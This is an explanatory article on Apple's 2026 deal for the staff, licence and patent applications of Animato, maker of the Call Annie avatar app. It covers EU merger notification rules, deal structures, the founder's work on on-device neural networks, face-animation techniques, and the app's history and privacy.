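# Apple's 2026 deal for the staff and patent applications of the AI avatar startup Animato

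## The deal in brief and the terms needed to understand it

Animato, Inc. is a small Californian company that made software for animated faces. Its best-known product, Call Annie, let people hold video calls with the chatbot ChatGPT. On 19 January 2026, Apple notified the European Commission, the executive body of the European Union, of a deal with Animato. The deal gives Apple the right to make job offers to certain Animato employees and hire them, a non-exclusive licence to Animato's intellectual property, and Animato's patent applications. The public learned of it on 19 May 2026, when technology news sites reported on the entry in a Commission database. MacRumors' *Apple Taps Virtual Avatar Firm Animato's Expertise and Intellectual Property* includes most of the entry's wording. The gap of exactly four months fits the Commission's rule, set out in its *Questions and answers* for large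 digital platforms, that summaries of such deals appear no earlier than four months after it receives the information.

Apple made a deal for Animato's staff and patent applications without buying the company, although some coverage calls it an acquisition. AppleInsider's *Apple Vision Pro Personas may be improved with Apple's new acquisition* opens by saying that Apple has acquired the firm, and even MacRumors, whose account of the terms is accurate, uses the word "acquisition". Mendes is more careful in *Apple strikes talent and IP deal with virtual avatar startup Animato*, writing that Apple gets access to the startup's talent and technology without buying it outright. ip fray's *Apple’s acqui-hire deal with AI avatar startup Animato includes patent applications*, a report from the patent trade press, also distinguishes the deal from full-company acquisitions.

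The headline of Road to VR's *Apple Acquires Key Talent & Patents Behind AI Avatar Company 'Animato'* is wrong in two other ways, though the article itself describes the terms correctly. First, according to Apple's notice, the company "will have the right to make employment offers to and hire certain employees", which doesn't establish how many people it approached or how many accepted. Second, Apple is acquiring patent applications, which are worth less than patents. AppleInsider also points out that the January date is most likely the day Apple filed the details, and not necessarily the day the deal closed.

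### Two kinds of avatar

An avatar is an animated figure or face on a screen that stands for a person or a program. Animato made both kinds.

A user-driven avatar copies the movements of a person in front of a camera or sensors. One example is Apple's Persona, the realistic face that the Vision Pro headset shows to other people in a video call. The headset covers the wearer's eyes, which would make an ordinary camera picture of little use, so Apple starts from a scan of the face. According to Road to VR, a downward-facing camera follows the mouth during the call, internal sensors follow the eyes and small facial movements, and machine learning software combines the readings into one moving 3D likeness. A user-driven avatar doesn't have to look like its user. Animato Studio, a Mac app, let people appear as fantasy figures or anime characters in video calls and live streams. It was a virtual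 camera, meaning software that a video-call program treats as a webcam.

In an AI-driven avatar, software rather than a person produces both the words and the movements. In Call Annie, ChatGPT supplied the conversation and an animated woman's face spoke it. Neowin's *This app lets you video chat with a ChatGPT-powered AI* reports that, according to the developers, the original picture came from the image generator Midjourney, and the phone itself animated the expressions in real time to match the generated speech.

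The two kinds share much of their engineering because both have to draw a believable face fast enough for conversation. But software for a Persona can measure a real face's movements, whereas software for Annie had to infer a face's movements from speech alone.

### Acqui-hires, licences and patent applications

Lawyers use the word "acqui-hire" in two senses. In the older sense, a buyer takes over a whole company mainly to get its engineers. Hutchinson (2026), writing in the *Harvard Business Law Review*, notes that the buyer also gains the company's assets and legal structure. In the newer sense, sometimes called a "reverse acquihire" by specialists, the buyer hires key staff and takes a non-exclusive licence to the technology, while the company survives under its existing owners. Cornerstone Research's *Acquihires and Labor Markets*, an account of a panel discussion, describes both structures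 and adds that competition lawyers often mean only the newer one when they say "acquihire". The Animato deal, which MacRumors calls a "structured acqui-hire", is of the newer kind, and "acqui-hire" has that meaning from here on.

A buyer may need a deal even though engineers can resign and take a job elsewhere. For the older kind of acqui-hire, Hutchinson cites the legal scholars John F. Coyle and Gregg D. Polsky, who explain the deals by social norms and the threat of informal sanctions. A founder who walks out on investors may need those investors again. A simpler reason applies to both kinds. Code written at a startup normally belongs to the startup, so engineers who move cannot simply take it with them. If the new employer wants them to keep using it, it has to buy or license the code.

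A non-exclusive licence is permission to use intellectual property that the owner may still use and license to others. Under such a licence, Apple could build Animato's animation code into a product, and Animato could still license the same code to one of Apple's competitors, unless another term of the contract prevented it. An exclusive licence would prevent Animato from licensing the code to the competitor.

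A patent application describes an invention and the rights the applicant wants over it. An examiner at a patent office decides whether the invention is new enough to deserve protection, and the office may grant the patent, grant a narrower one or refuse. Until it grants a patent, the applicant cannot go to court to stop others from using the invention. For example, a startup that has applied for a patent on a way of matching a drawn mouth to synthetic speech cannot yet make a rival stop using the same method, but may be able to if the patent is granted. A company that buys the application takes the applicant's place and will own any patent that results.

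### Gatekeepers and concentrations

A staffing deal between two Californian companies reached a public database in Brussels because of the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU regulation that places special duties on the largest digital platforms. A company under those duties is a gatekeeper. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) sets three tests: a significant impact on the EU's internal market, a service that is an important gateway between businesses and their customers, and an entrenched position that is likely to last. Each test comes with figures at which the Commission presumes that a company passes:

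- For impact, the company offers the same service in at least three EU countries and has either €7.5 billion in yearly EU turnover in each of the last three financial years or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one.
- For the gateway, the service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.
- For the entrenched position, the service has reached those user numbers in each of the last three financial years.

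The European Commission designated Apple as one of the first six gatekeepers on 6 September 2023. The Commission's *Gatekeepers Portal* lists four Apple services: the App Store, the iPhone's operating system iOS, the Safari browser and, since April 2024, the iPad's operating system.

A gatekeeper must tell the Commission about intended concentrations in the digital sector, through an Article 14 notification. "Concentration" is the merger-law term for a lasting change of control over a business. The Council of the European Union's *EC Merger Regulation* (2004) includes mergers, certain joint ventures, and cases where one company gains control of all or part of another "by purchase of securities or assets, by contract or by any other means". Control means the possibility of exercising decisive influence, and a right to use a company's assets can be enough to confer it, even if no shares are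 bought.

The Commission regarded Microsoft's 2024 deal with the AI company Inflection as a concentration, even though Microsoft did not buy the company. Microsoft hired Inflection's two co-founders, made job offers to most of its staff and took a non-exclusive licence to its intellectual property. The Commission gave two reasons in a statement of 18 September 2024, which IEU Monitoring (2024) reproduced. The deal involved everything necessary for Microsoft to take over Inflection's position in chatbots and in the large AI models behind them, and Inflection had announced that it was turning to a different business. The Commission never reviewed the deal's effect on competition, because the seven EU countries that had asked for a review withdrew their requests after a court ruling in another case. The CMA, Britain's competition regulator, ran its own merger inquiry. Its *Microsoft / Inflection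 inquiry* (2024) records that it cleared the hiring and the associated arrangements on 4 September 2024.

Like Microsoft's deal with Inflection, the Animato deal consists mainly of job offers and a non-exclusive licence. This similarity does not settle how the law classifies the Animato deal, because the Commission based its view of Inflection on how much had moved to Microsoft and what Inflection did next. Apple's notification does not settle the question either, since it came from Apple and is not a Commission ruling.

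### Three ways to obtain a startup's work

A large company that wants what a startup has made can buy the startup's shares, buy some of its assets, or hire its people and license the technology. The table shows the usual outcome of each option, with the Animato deal in the last row.

| Deal | Who owns the company afterwards | Who owns the code | Who owns the patents and applications |
|---|---|---|---|
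| Share purchase | The buyer | The startup, which now belongs to the buyer | The startup, which now belongs to the buyer |
| Asset purchase | The existing shareholders | The buyer, if the contract includes the code | The buyer, if the contract includes them |
| Acqui-hire with a licence | The existing shareholders | The startup; the buyer may use it | The startup, unless the contract transfers them |
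| Apple and Animato | The existing shareholders | Animato; Apple has a non-exclusive licence | Apple, for the patent applications |

In a share purchase, the startup changes owners but remains the same legal entity. It keeps its contracts, debts and legal disputes, so the buyer takes on its liabilities along with its assets. The staff keep the same employer, at least at first. An acqui-hire in the older sense normally takes this form, and according to Cornerstone Research, the buyer often winds the company down shortly afterwards.

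In an asset purchase, the buyer chooses which parts of a company to buy. The closest example is Apple's deal with TrueMeeting, another avatar company. MacRumors reports that Apple acquired TrueMeeting's technology, intellectual property and physical assets in January 2025. Staff can move as part of the same transaction. Boyce (2025), reporting for the regulatory news service MLex, described the TrueMeeting deal as one for assets and staff, and contrasted it with a deal to hire employees from WhyLabs, an AI-monitoring company. In an asset purchase, the buyer pays the startup, which still exists and has to pay its own debts.

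On paper, an acqui-hire leaves more with the startup than other kinds of deal do. The startup keeps its name, its code and its shareholders, and each employee can turn the job offer down. But the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, argues that these deals often hollow out the remaining company. Animato shows some signs of this. According to MacRumors, the App Store listings for Call Annie and Animato Studio are gone, and the Call Annie website describes the app as discontinued.

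Some deals fit more than one row of the table. Animato's is an acqui-hire combined with a small asset purchase, because Apple takes ownership of the patent applications but not of the rest of the intellectual property. If a patent office grants those applications, Apple will own patents on inventions made at Animato, although it never owned the company.

### Timeline

- October 2022: Francesco Rossi, who had spent seven years at Apple, founds Animato.
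- April 2023: Animato releases Call Annie. Early coverage includes PetaPixel's *Unsettling App Gives ChatGPT a Face and Lets You Talk to ‘Her’* (2023), from 28 April.
- 6 September 2023: The Commission designates Apple as a gatekeeper under the DMA.
- January 2025: Apple buys technology and other assets from TrueMeeting.
- 19 January 2026: Date of Apple's notification to the Commission about Animato.
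- 19 May 2026: MacRumors, AppleInsider and 9to5Mac report the Animato deal.
- 9 October 2026: Mendes (2026), in *Apple acqui-hires AI startup founded by former NotebookLM developers*, reports that the Commission's site now lists Huxe, at least the fourth AI-related Apple deal disclosed in 2026.
- 30 October 2026: The Commission posts a notice about Ascend.io, a Californian data-automation company. MacTechNews' *Apple übernimmt nächstes KI-Startup* describes this deal, the one for Huxe and a third for the audio company Samplab as acqui-hires, and dates all of them to June.

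## 2022: a former Apple engineer founds Animato

Francesco Rossi joined Apple's computer vision department in May 2015. Most of what is publicly known about Rossi's time there comes from Rossi's LinkedIn profile, which AppleInsider quoted when the Animato deal came to light. According to the profile, Rossi led work on "the framework that runs inference of the deep learning networks" behind face and scene recognition in Photos, Apple's picture library app. Inference means running a neural network after it has been trained, so the job was more about making the networks run quickly and in little memory on a phone than inventing ways to recognise faces. Rossi later became a software engineering manager, moved to "cool projects" in AI and machine learning in 2021, and left Apple in 2022.

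Patent records fit this account. Trea, a patent database, lists 18 patents granted to Apple with Rossi as an inventor. Their titles mention memory allocation for neural networks, sharing a graphics processor (GPU) and "compiling models for dedicated hardware". One of the patents, *Compiling code for a machine learning model* (Avery, Dhanani and colleagues, 2021), describes turning a neural network into program code for a specialised processor, with a memory allocation for each layer. Rossi is one of its eight inventors. The database matches patents by inventor name, but the subjects are so close to those in Rossi's LinkedIn profile that a mix-up is unlikely.

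### Running neural networks on a phone

Apple's *An On-device Deep Neural Network for Face Detection* explains the problems that engineers in this area faced. Apple published the article in November 2017, as MacRumors reported in *Deep Neural Networks for Face Detection Explained on Apple's Machine Learning Journal* (2017). Most companies then ran such networks on servers, but Apple ruled that out for privacy reasons. Photos are encrypted before they reach its iCloud service, and only devices registered to the user's account can decrypt them. The networks therefore had to run on the iPhone itself, where they shared memory and processors with every other app.

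Apple's most accurate face detectors mostly had more than 20 layers and were too big to load into the phone's memory. So the engineers trained a much smaller network (the "student") to reproduce the outputs of a big one (the "teacher"), and put only the student on the phone. Because a network runs its layers in order, they also saved memory by overwriting each layer's results once later layers had used them.

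The graphics processor also draws the screen, so scrolling and animations stutter if a network occupies it for too long. Apple split the work for each layer into pieces that took less than a millisecond, which let the phone draw the screen between them.

These techniques matter more for live video than for a photo library. Photos groups faces by person periodically, typically overnight while the phone charges, and nobody notices if that takes an extra hour. In a video call, a picture that arrives late is useless. The software also has to run for the whole call without overheating the device or draining its battery, while sharing processors with the calling app.

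Rossi also worked on live video at Apple, or at least patented ideas for it. Several of the patents concern style transfer, in which a neural network redraws a picture in a particular style, such as a painter's. AppleInsider's *Deep learning networks could be used to smoothly apply art styles* names Rossi and Bartlomiej W. Rymkowski as the inventors of a system that does this across a sequence of images. A network that treats each frame separately can make the result flicker, so the system includes a control for how closely each frame should match the ones before it. The claim reproduced in RPX's *Real-time selection of DNN style transfer networks from DNN sets* covers keeping several networks for the same style, each suited to different levels of device performance, and choosing between them according to how the device is performing at that moment. Of Rossi's known work at Apple, this is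 the closest to Animato's first product, which also altered camera pictures in real time.

### The company and its funding

Rossi formed Animato in the San Francisco area in October 2022, according to the same LinkedIn profile. Coverage of the Apple deal names no other founder or employee. Apple's notice refers to "certain employees", so Animato had more than one person on staff, but no headcount is on record. When AppleInsider looked for the company in May 2026, it found no website or social media presence.

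Animato had at least one outside backer. AI Grant, a startup programme created by the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, includes Animato in its first batch of companies, next to the search company Perplexity and the code editor Cursor. The programme's published terms, on a page inviting applications by July 2023, were:

- a $250,000 investment
- $350,000 in credits for Microsoft's Azure cloud service
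- smaller credits from other suppliers, including $50,000 from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT

There is no public record of how much Animato received, and the first batch may have had different terms. There is also no public record of a larger funding round.

The investment is a SAFE, or "simple agreement for future equity". The investor pays at once and receives shares later, usually when the startup next sells shares at an agreed price. AI Grant's version is uncapped, meaning it sets no upper limit on the valuation used to calculate the investor's number of shares. AI Grant invests only in companies incorporated in Delaware, so Animato was probably a Delaware corporation with its office in California, a common arrangement for American startups.

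AI Grant's list describes Animato as "video chat with AI characters", which fits Call Annie better than Animato's Mac app, in which a person controls the character. Rossi may therefore have planned AI-driven avatars from the start, but AI Grant could equally have written or updated the entry after Call Annie came out in April 2023.

### Animato Studio and BeSanta

Animato's free Mac app, Animato Studio, let users control avatars. On the App Store, the company advertised avatars ranging from "fantasy characters to politicians, models and anime characters", and it suggested using them for fun or as a "privacy filter" in public streams and chats. The app worked as a virtual camera with FaceTime, Zoom and Google Meet, and users could also stream their character live on Twitch, YouTube or Twitter.

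Version 1.1 added more than 100 characters and a feature called Face Swap for personalising them. Animato did not explain the feature, but in other software the name usually means putting the face from one picture onto the figure in another. Users could presumably put their own faces on characters such as a knight or a queen.

The listing has a 2022 copyright notice but no release date. The software requires macOS 13, which Apple released in October 2022, and the listing gives the M1 and M2 as the compatible chips. Apple announced the M3 in October 2023, so the description probably dates from between those two months.

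The app ran only on Macs with Apple silicon, the chips that Apple designs itself. Animato said this was because the app "uses advanced on-device AI algorithms". Unlike older Macs with Intel processors, all Apple silicon Macs have a Neural Engine, which Apple describes as a coprocessor optimised for running deep neural networks with little energy. Animato did not say that its software used the Neural Engine, though the restriction makes it likely.

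The privacy details also suggest that the video stayed on the Mac. Animato declared that the app might collect contact information, identifiers, usage data and diagnostics. It did not declare photos or video, which have their own category on Apple's form. Developers fill in these forms themselves, so this is Animato's own account.

Animato also released BeSanta, an app for recording videos as Santa Claus. Road to VR reports that it is now defunct.

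### How one face can drive another

Animato never published the method behind Animato Studio. Researchers have published several ways to make a still portrait copy a person's movements, however, and most of them follow the same five steps:

1. **Detect the face.** A network finds the user's face in the camera picture, and the software cuts out that part.
2. **Extract pose and expression.** Pose is the position and angle of the head. Expression is the shape of the mouth, eyes and brows. The software reduces both to a small set of numbers.
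3. **Apply the motion to the portrait.** The software works out how each part of the still picture must shift, turn or stretch to match the user.
4. **Fill in hidden areas.** A portrait with a closed mouth contains no teeth, and one that faces forward shows little of the side of the head. A network has to invent whatever the movement uncovers.
5. **Output the frame.** The software passes the finished picture to the virtual camera and starts on the next one.

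A widely used version of steps 2 to 4 comes from Siarohin, Lathuilière and colleagues (2019), in *First Order Motion Model for Image Animation*. Their software finds ten keypoints in the portrait and the same ten in the user's camera picture. Nobody tells the network where to put the points; it learns to place them wherever they help most in describing movement. For every pixel in the new frame, the software then has to decide which part of the portrait belongs there. Near any one keypoint, the rule is:

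p ≈ s + J(z − d)

Here z is the pixel's position in the new frame, d is the keypoint's position in the user's picture, and s is the keypoint's position in the portrait. J is a two-by-two matrix that describes how the area around the keypoint has turned or stretched between the two pictures. The result, p, is the place in the portrait to copy from.

Suppose a keypoint lies at the corner of the mouth, and the user's smile has made the mouth 25% wider than it is in the portrait. Horizontally, J is then 1/1.25, or 0.8. To fill the pixel five places to the right of the corner in the new frame, the software uses the pixel four places to the right of the corner in the portrait. Repeating this across the mouth stretches the portrait's lips to match the smile.

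Each keypoint has its own rule, and a second network sets the weight of each rule at each pixel. The same network marks the areas that the portrait doesn't show. The software moves a compressed description of the portrait around rather than its actual colours, and a final network turns that description into the frame and fills in the marked areas.

The researchers trained the system on pairs of frames from the same video, using one as the portrait and the other as the driving picture. Since both show the same person, the second frame is also the correct answer. The software can compare its output with that frame, so no one has to label anything by hand.

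If the software copies keypoint positions directly from a broad-faced user to a thin-faced character, the character's face becomes broad. Siarohin and colleagues instead measure how far the user's keypoints have moved since the first frame and apply only that change to the portrait. This works well only if the user starts in roughly the same pose as the portrait. A later system, *LivePortrait* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), separates the face's shape from its pose and expression, so the software can keep the character's shape and take the pose and expression from the user.

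More recent systems often use diffusion models, which create a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in several steps. *PersonaLive!* (2025), by Li, Pun and colleagues, is one such system, designed for live streaming. It still extracts the user's pose and expression, but a diffusion model then generates the frames, using the portrait as a guide to the person's appearance. Such models generally cope better with areas the portrait does not show, because they learn to create whole pictures, not only to rearrange an existing one. They are also slower, because each step requires another run of a large network. Li and colleagues reduced the number of steps and generated the video in short chunks, which made their system 7 to 22 times faster than earlier diffusion methods for the same task.

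Animato Studio came too early to use either of the two later systems, but the 2019 method was already public. The app's characters and its size suggest that Animato used something like it. The characters included politicians and models, who need realistic faces, and those are easier to take from a picture than to build in 3D. The app was 83.1 MB in one version of the listing and 119.1 MB in Animato's later one. With more than 100 characters, that allows an average of at most about 1.2 MB each, even if the program itself took up no space. This is enough for a good still picture but tight for a detailed 3D model with surface textures. The evidence is not conclusive, because the app could have downloaded characters after installation, and simple 3D models can be small.

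### The time available for each frame

Video calls commonly run at about 30 frames a second, or one frame about every 33 milliseconds, and all five steps have to keep up with that rate.

Apple's figures for Photos show that its networks could run well within that time. In 2021, its face recognition network took under 4 milliseconds, about an eighth of a frame, to turn a picture of a face into a set of identifying numbers on the Neural Engine of a recent iPhone. Apple says this was eight times faster than on a graphics processor, which implies that a graphics processor would need roughly 30 milliseconds, nearly the whole frame. Apple's scene recognition network took just under 9.7 milliseconds on an iPhone 13 and used 24.6 MB of memory. The M1 and M2 chips have Neural Engines of the same generations as the iPhone 12 and iPhone 13, so these figures are a fair guide to what Animato had to work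 with.

Both of those networks only analyse a picture. An avatar app also has to draw one, which usually takes more work, and the work increases with the size of the picture. The 2019 method produced frames of 256 by 256 pixels, and a standard 1280 by 720 video frame has 14 times as many pixels. Guo and colleagues reported that *LivePortrait* took 12.8 milliseconds per frame, but they ran it on an Nvidia RTX 4090, a desktop graphics card far more powerful than the graphics processor in an M1 or M2.

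Software can raise its frame rate by working on two frames at once. Suppose that reading the user's face takes 15 milliseconds on the Neural Engine and drawing the character takes 30 on the graphics processor. Doing one after the other takes 45 milliseconds, which allows only 22 frames a second. If the Neural Engine starts on the next frame while the graphics processor is still drawing the current one, the app can produce 30 frames a second, because each processor finishes its step within the 33.3 milliseconds available per frame. Each drawing still reaches the screen at least 45 milliseconds after the camera captures the user's face, and the video call adds its own delay.

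When even that is too slow, the app has to draw a smaller picture, skip frames or switch to a lighter network. Rossi's style-transfer patent at Apple covered the last option. Animato did not disclose whether Animato Studio used it or what frame rate the app reached.

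## 2023 to 2025: Call Annie, from a face for ChatGPT to a language tutor

Animato Studio needed a person in front of the camera, but Animato's next product replaced that person with ChatGPT. The first version had no face, only a phone number. Android Sage's *You can now call ChatGPT and talk to AI using Call Sam* (4 April 2023) describes a service called Call Sam, with "Sam" short for Samantha, that had numbers in the United States, Canada, France, Australia and Britain. OpenAI had recently opened ChatGPT to other companies' software, but its own app did not yet let people talk to the chatbot aloud.

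Callers first heard a recorded greeting warning that the service transcribed the call and that the answers might be wrong, according to Lifehacker Australia. Android Sage compared Samantha to the AI of the same name in the film *Her*, but Animato never explained the name.

When Lifehacker Australia tried the service, its name was changing from Sam to Call Annie. The iPhone app came out on 26 April 2023, according to *CallAnnie*, a page on the app-tracking site AppWisp. The app's internal identifier, "ai.animato.callsam", still contained "Sam".

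### One exchange, step by step

In an early review, Whitney (2023), in *This free iPhone app lets you video chat*, describes asking how long it takes to drive from New York to Washington. The app gave an answer and then asked whether Whitney had ever made the trip. Each such exchange went through four steps:

1. Software turned the user's speech into text.
2. The app sent the text to ChatGPT, which wrote a reply.
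3. A speech synthesiser read the reply in Annie's voice.
4. The phone animated Annie's Midjourney portrait so that the lips and expression matched the voice.

The developers confirmed most of this on Reddit in the days after the launch. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new virtual assistant has freaked me out* summarises their post, which covers the ChatGPT text, the generated speech, the Midjourney portrait and the animation on the device. Neowin quotes their replies to users, in which they added that only the transcript went to ChatGPT. They did not name the speech recogniser or the synthesiser.

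It is also unclear where the speech recognition ran. iDownloadBlog says it ran on the phone, but the same article claims that the whole app ran on the device without the cloud, which cannot be right if ChatGPT wrote the replies. On the Samantha phone line, at least, a server must have recognized the speech, since an ordinary phone call carries only sound.

The app showed users a video of Annie but did not process video of them, so it could not respond to a smile or a puzzled look. By 30 May 2023 it could accept still photos. Users discussed the feature on the *Call Annie* page of AppleVis, a website for blind and low-vision users of Apple products. Rossi replied there the next day that the app used an "image captioner", a network that describes a picture in words, and warned that it could invent details. ChatGPT presumably received the caption as text, as it did the user's speech. One user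 found that the app could answer about five questions on a photo before losing track of it.

### Why video needed an iPhone 12

Video calls worked only on the iPhone 12 and later models. Users of older iPhones got only sound. The App Store description gave the Neural Engine as the reason, but the app required iOS 16, and every iPhone that can run iOS 16 has a Neural Engine, so the limit was probably about speed. The iPhone 12's Neural Engine has 16 cores, twice as many as the iPhone 11's, and is from the same generation as the one in the M1, the oldest Mac chip that could run the app.

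When a user on AppleVis complained that the app heated up the phone, Rossi answered that drawing the avatar "uses a lot of CPU" (the phone's general-purpose processor). Users could save power by switching the face off with a button on the call screen.

Annie's face was not available in web browsers at first, also because of the need for speed. The developers said that a browser could not use the Neural Engine as efficiently as an installed app, according to Digital Trends' *You can now video chat with a ChatGPT AI*. Özergin (2023) repeated that explanation on 28 April in *ChatGPT video chat app Call Annie AI personifies the chatbot experience*. But Whitney wrote on 1 May that the app was "designed for iOS and for the web".

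Both can be right, because the web version had sound. The directory entry Beyond the AI's *Call Annie* (2023), added on 5 May, lists "web audio" as one way to reach the service. Rossi also lists it in an undated answer on another directory page, *Call Annie*. Lifehacker Australia had already found that people could sign in online and "call" from a computer when the iPhone app had no reviews. A web version with sound therefore existed by early May 2023, and possibly by launch day. None of these accounts describes a moving face in the browser.

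TechRadar also mentions an Android app, but the other launch reports describe an app for iPhones and Macs only. An Android version had followed by December 2025, when Similarweb's *Análisis de la app CallAnnie* listed one on Google's app store.

### From sound to a moving face

Animato did not publish how its software turned Annie's voice into facial movements, but a common approach describes the face at each moment as a resting face plus a mixture of standard movements:

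F(t) = F₀ + w₁(t)B₁ + w₂(t)B₂ + …

F₀ is the resting face. Each B is one movement at full strength, such as opening the jaw, rounding the lips or raising the brows. Animators call these movements blendshapes. Each w is a weight, usually between 0 and 1, that sets how strongly the movement applies at time t. If opening the jaw fully lowers the bottom lip by 20 pixels, a weight of 0.6 lowers it by 12.

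A network trained on videos of people talking learns to predict the weights from short slices of sound. In the word "map", the lips have to close for the "m", open for the vowel and close again for the "p". At 30 frames a second, a vowel lasting 150 milliseconds leaves only four or five frames for the mouth to open and start closing. Speakers also begin to shape their lips before they make a sound, so the network needs to process a little of the audio that follows.

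An app like Call Annie can look ahead at the sound because its synthesiser produces a whole sentence before the app plays any of it. Systems that generate video while the sound is still arriving cannot do this. In *Voice agents with Realtime Video*, Primas (2026) explains that the avatar company LemonSlice lets its video model use only past sound and pictures during training, because the later ones do not exist yet in a live conversation.

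Once it has the weights, the software can draw the face much as it would for a user-driven avatar. Qualcomm (2024), a maker of phone chips, describes a system like this for avatars that copy a person. One network turns the camera image into a list of expression and gaze values, and a second turns that list into a 3D face. Both run on the chip's neural processor. In principle, replacing the first network with one that takes in sound would make the avatar AI-driven without changing the second.

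Sound determines lip movements fairly closely, but head and eye movements much less. People may nod on a stressed word or keep still, and both look natural. The software therefore has to learn typical movements from video or follow a designer's rules. Rossi told AppleVis users that Animato had designed Annie's animation "to move in a slow and relaxing manner".

The designer also has to decide what the face does while the user talks. A reviewer in the US App Store, on a page for version 3.5.3 of Animato's *Call Annie*, complained of "creepy nods" that were meant to look like listening, and TechRadar's reviewer also felt most uncomfortable while Annie was listening. But Siegal thought the facial movements during both listening and speaking helped give Annie "a surprisingly human presence". In 2026, after the app had ended, Primas said that conversations with avatars still felt awkward, partly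 because the avatars showed no emotional response while the other person spoke.

### How long a reply takes

Animato published no figures for its response time, but the table gives a rough budget. Gradium's fast speech synthesiser alone needs more than 200 milliseconds, according to AI Engineer's transcript of *Voice AI* (Zeghidour, 2026), a talk by a co-founder of the company. In human conversation, people take about 200 milliseconds in total to understand, think of an answer and start speaking. The synthesiser figure is measured, but the other figures in the table are assumptions for illustration.

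| Step | Milliseconds | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting to be sure that the user has finished | 500 | Assumption |
| Completing the transcript | 100 | Assumption |
| Receiving ChatGPT's first sentence | 900 | Assumption: 400 to start, then ten words at 20 words a second |
| Starting the speech | 200 | Lower bound from Gradium's 2026 system |
| Drawing the first frame | 50 | Assumption, close to the 45 in the earlier Animato Studio example |
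| Total | 1,750 | |

The third row assumes that the app starts speaking after one sentence, while ChatGPT is still writing the rest. At the same rate, a 100-word reply takes 5.4 seconds to write, so an app that waited for the full reply would start speaking 4.5 seconds later.

The face accounts for about 3% of the delay in this budget. The hard part of animating Annie was producing frames on time for the whole call. A face could even make the wait easier to bear by giving the user something to look at.

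Shortening the 500-millisecond wait would save the most time, but the app might then take a pause for breath as the end of a question and interrupt the user. This matters more for people speaking a foreign language, who often stop to look for a word.

### The cost of a face on a phone and on a server

Because the phone drew the face, each extra minute of video cost Animato almost nothing, but it drained the user's battery and warmed the phone. Animato still had to pay for ChatGPT's replies, and for speech recognition and synthesis if those ran on a server.

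A company that draws the face on its own servers pays for computing throughout each call. Suppose a graphics processor rents for $1 an hour and can animate four faces at once. The face alone would then cost 25 cents per hour of conversation. A user who talks for half an hour a day, or 15 hours a month, would cost the company $3.75 a month. A subscription could cover that, but Call Annie was free in April 2023, and 100,000 such users would have cost $375,000 a month.

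Server costs have since fallen. Primas said that LemonSlice charges its customers roughly what an audio model costs, even though its avatars have moving bodies and hands and video contains far more data than sound. Primas gave no hourly price and said that consumer apps need even cheaper generation. A server also adds delay. One that produces video in half-second blocks and only just keeps pace with the conversation takes half a second to make the first block, ten times the table's figure for drawing on the phone.

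Companies still develop avatars that run on users' own devices. CMOtech UK reports that Rapport, which makes facial animation software, has partnered with the voice company Neuphonic. The companies say they use ordinary processors because graphics hardware is too expensive or impractical for many uses, and that local processing reduces delay and keeps users' data on the device. The same reasoning fits Call Annie, except that the app sent the transcript to ChatGPT.

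The disadvantage of Animato's approach was that it worked on fewer devices. A server can send the same video to an old iPhone, an Android phone or a browser, but Animato had to fit its animation to each kind of chip. It began with the Apple hardware that Rossi knew best.

### A viral launch

On launch day, Chris Frantz posted a recording of a call with Annie on Twitter and described it as "surprisingly human". By 28 April it had 5.4 million views, according to PetaPixel. Frantz stressed that the recording showed the real response speed. Users on AppleVis also praised the quick replies, and one wrote that Microsoft's Bing chatbot took longer to answer.

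Almost everyone disliked Annie's voice. Reviewers called it robotic, and the app mispronounced some words, especially foreign ones. TechRadar's reviewer thought the lip movements matched the words well but found that replies that work as text can sound like lectures when spoken aloud. A question about yoga habits led to a history of yoga, which the reviewer could stop by saying "hold on".

When Frantz asked about food, Annie said she loved Italian cooking and had studied art and engineering at college in Florence. The app introduced her to TechRadar's reviewer as a 30-year-old digital freelancer. A language model playing a person will readily supply such details because it has learned from people's writing about their lives. Animato probably hadn't written this backstory itself, since, according to Whitney, the developers listed a character and backstory among the features still to come.

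Several users reported that the app rejected the name Annie and called itself Samantha. The developers promised to fix this soon. The most likely cause is that the app and the older phone line used some or all of the same instructions to ChatGPT. The phone line kept the name Samantha for much longer, as the reviewer who disliked the nods found.

The developers told one user that the assistant was "more of a 'proof of concept' than final version", but some people relied on it. In *Call Annie*, Hinkle (2023) describes showing the app to Joe, a lonely friend in assisted living, after asking Joe's hospice social worker for advice. Joe talked philosophy with the avatar, listened to short meditations and swapped jokes. The on-screen note that Annie was an AI did not bother him. Hinkle writes that Joe also became more comfortable with video calls to human friends.

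### Privacy

The App Store description promised that conversations were "always confidential", which mattered because people might tell a friendly face things that they would not type into a search box. Digital Trends pointed out that Animato listed no security measures there and did not say whether it trained its systems on the conversations. The developers answered some of these concerns on Reddit, saying that they saved no voice recordings, sold no data to third parties, and let users delete their history. They did save transcripts of everything users said.

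Lifehacker Australia advised readers to stick with the phone line because the app's privacy label listed so much data. A later label, for version 3.0.7 of Animato's *Call Annie*, stated that the company might link contact information, search history and identifiers to a user's identity. It listed "user content", the category that would normally include transcripts, as data not linked to identity. By version 4.6.3 of Animato's *CallAnnie*, the label also stated that Animato might use identifiers to track people across other companies' apps and websites. Animato still promised confidentiality in the app's description. That promise does not strictly conflict with the label, since an advertising identifier does not reveal what someone said in a call, but a user who read only the description would not have expected the tracking.

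### New characters and language lessons

In early June 2023 Animato released two more characters, Luna and Bro9000, through codes on its Discord chat server. A user on AppleVis reported that Luna had a better voice and that Bro9000 said "bro" a lot. By 14 June anyone could choose a character in the app. Later versions let users make and publish their own characters.

A French reviewer of version 4.5.3 of Animato's *Call Annie* practised English with a therapist, a philosopher, a K-pop idol and George Washington. But one American complained on Apptail's *AI Language Tutor* page that all the characters they had made, which they called "animatos", had the same personality and the same female voice, even the male characters.

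Language practice was one of the app's listed uses from the start, along with travel tips and company on a bad day. Animato later renamed the app "Call Annie: Language Learning", with the subtitle "Speak English with AI Friend". The exact date of the change is unknown. Version 3.0.7 already had the new title, and its listing names Apple's Vision Pro headset as a compatible device, so that copy of the page dates from about early 2024 or later.

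The new focus suited the product because language learners need to practise conversation, while someone looking up a fact can read the answer faster than Annie could speak it. Many learners are also afraid of making mistakes in front of people. A British user wrote on Apptail's *AI Language Tutor* page that this fear had kept them from practising English with anyone, and that Annie solved the problem.

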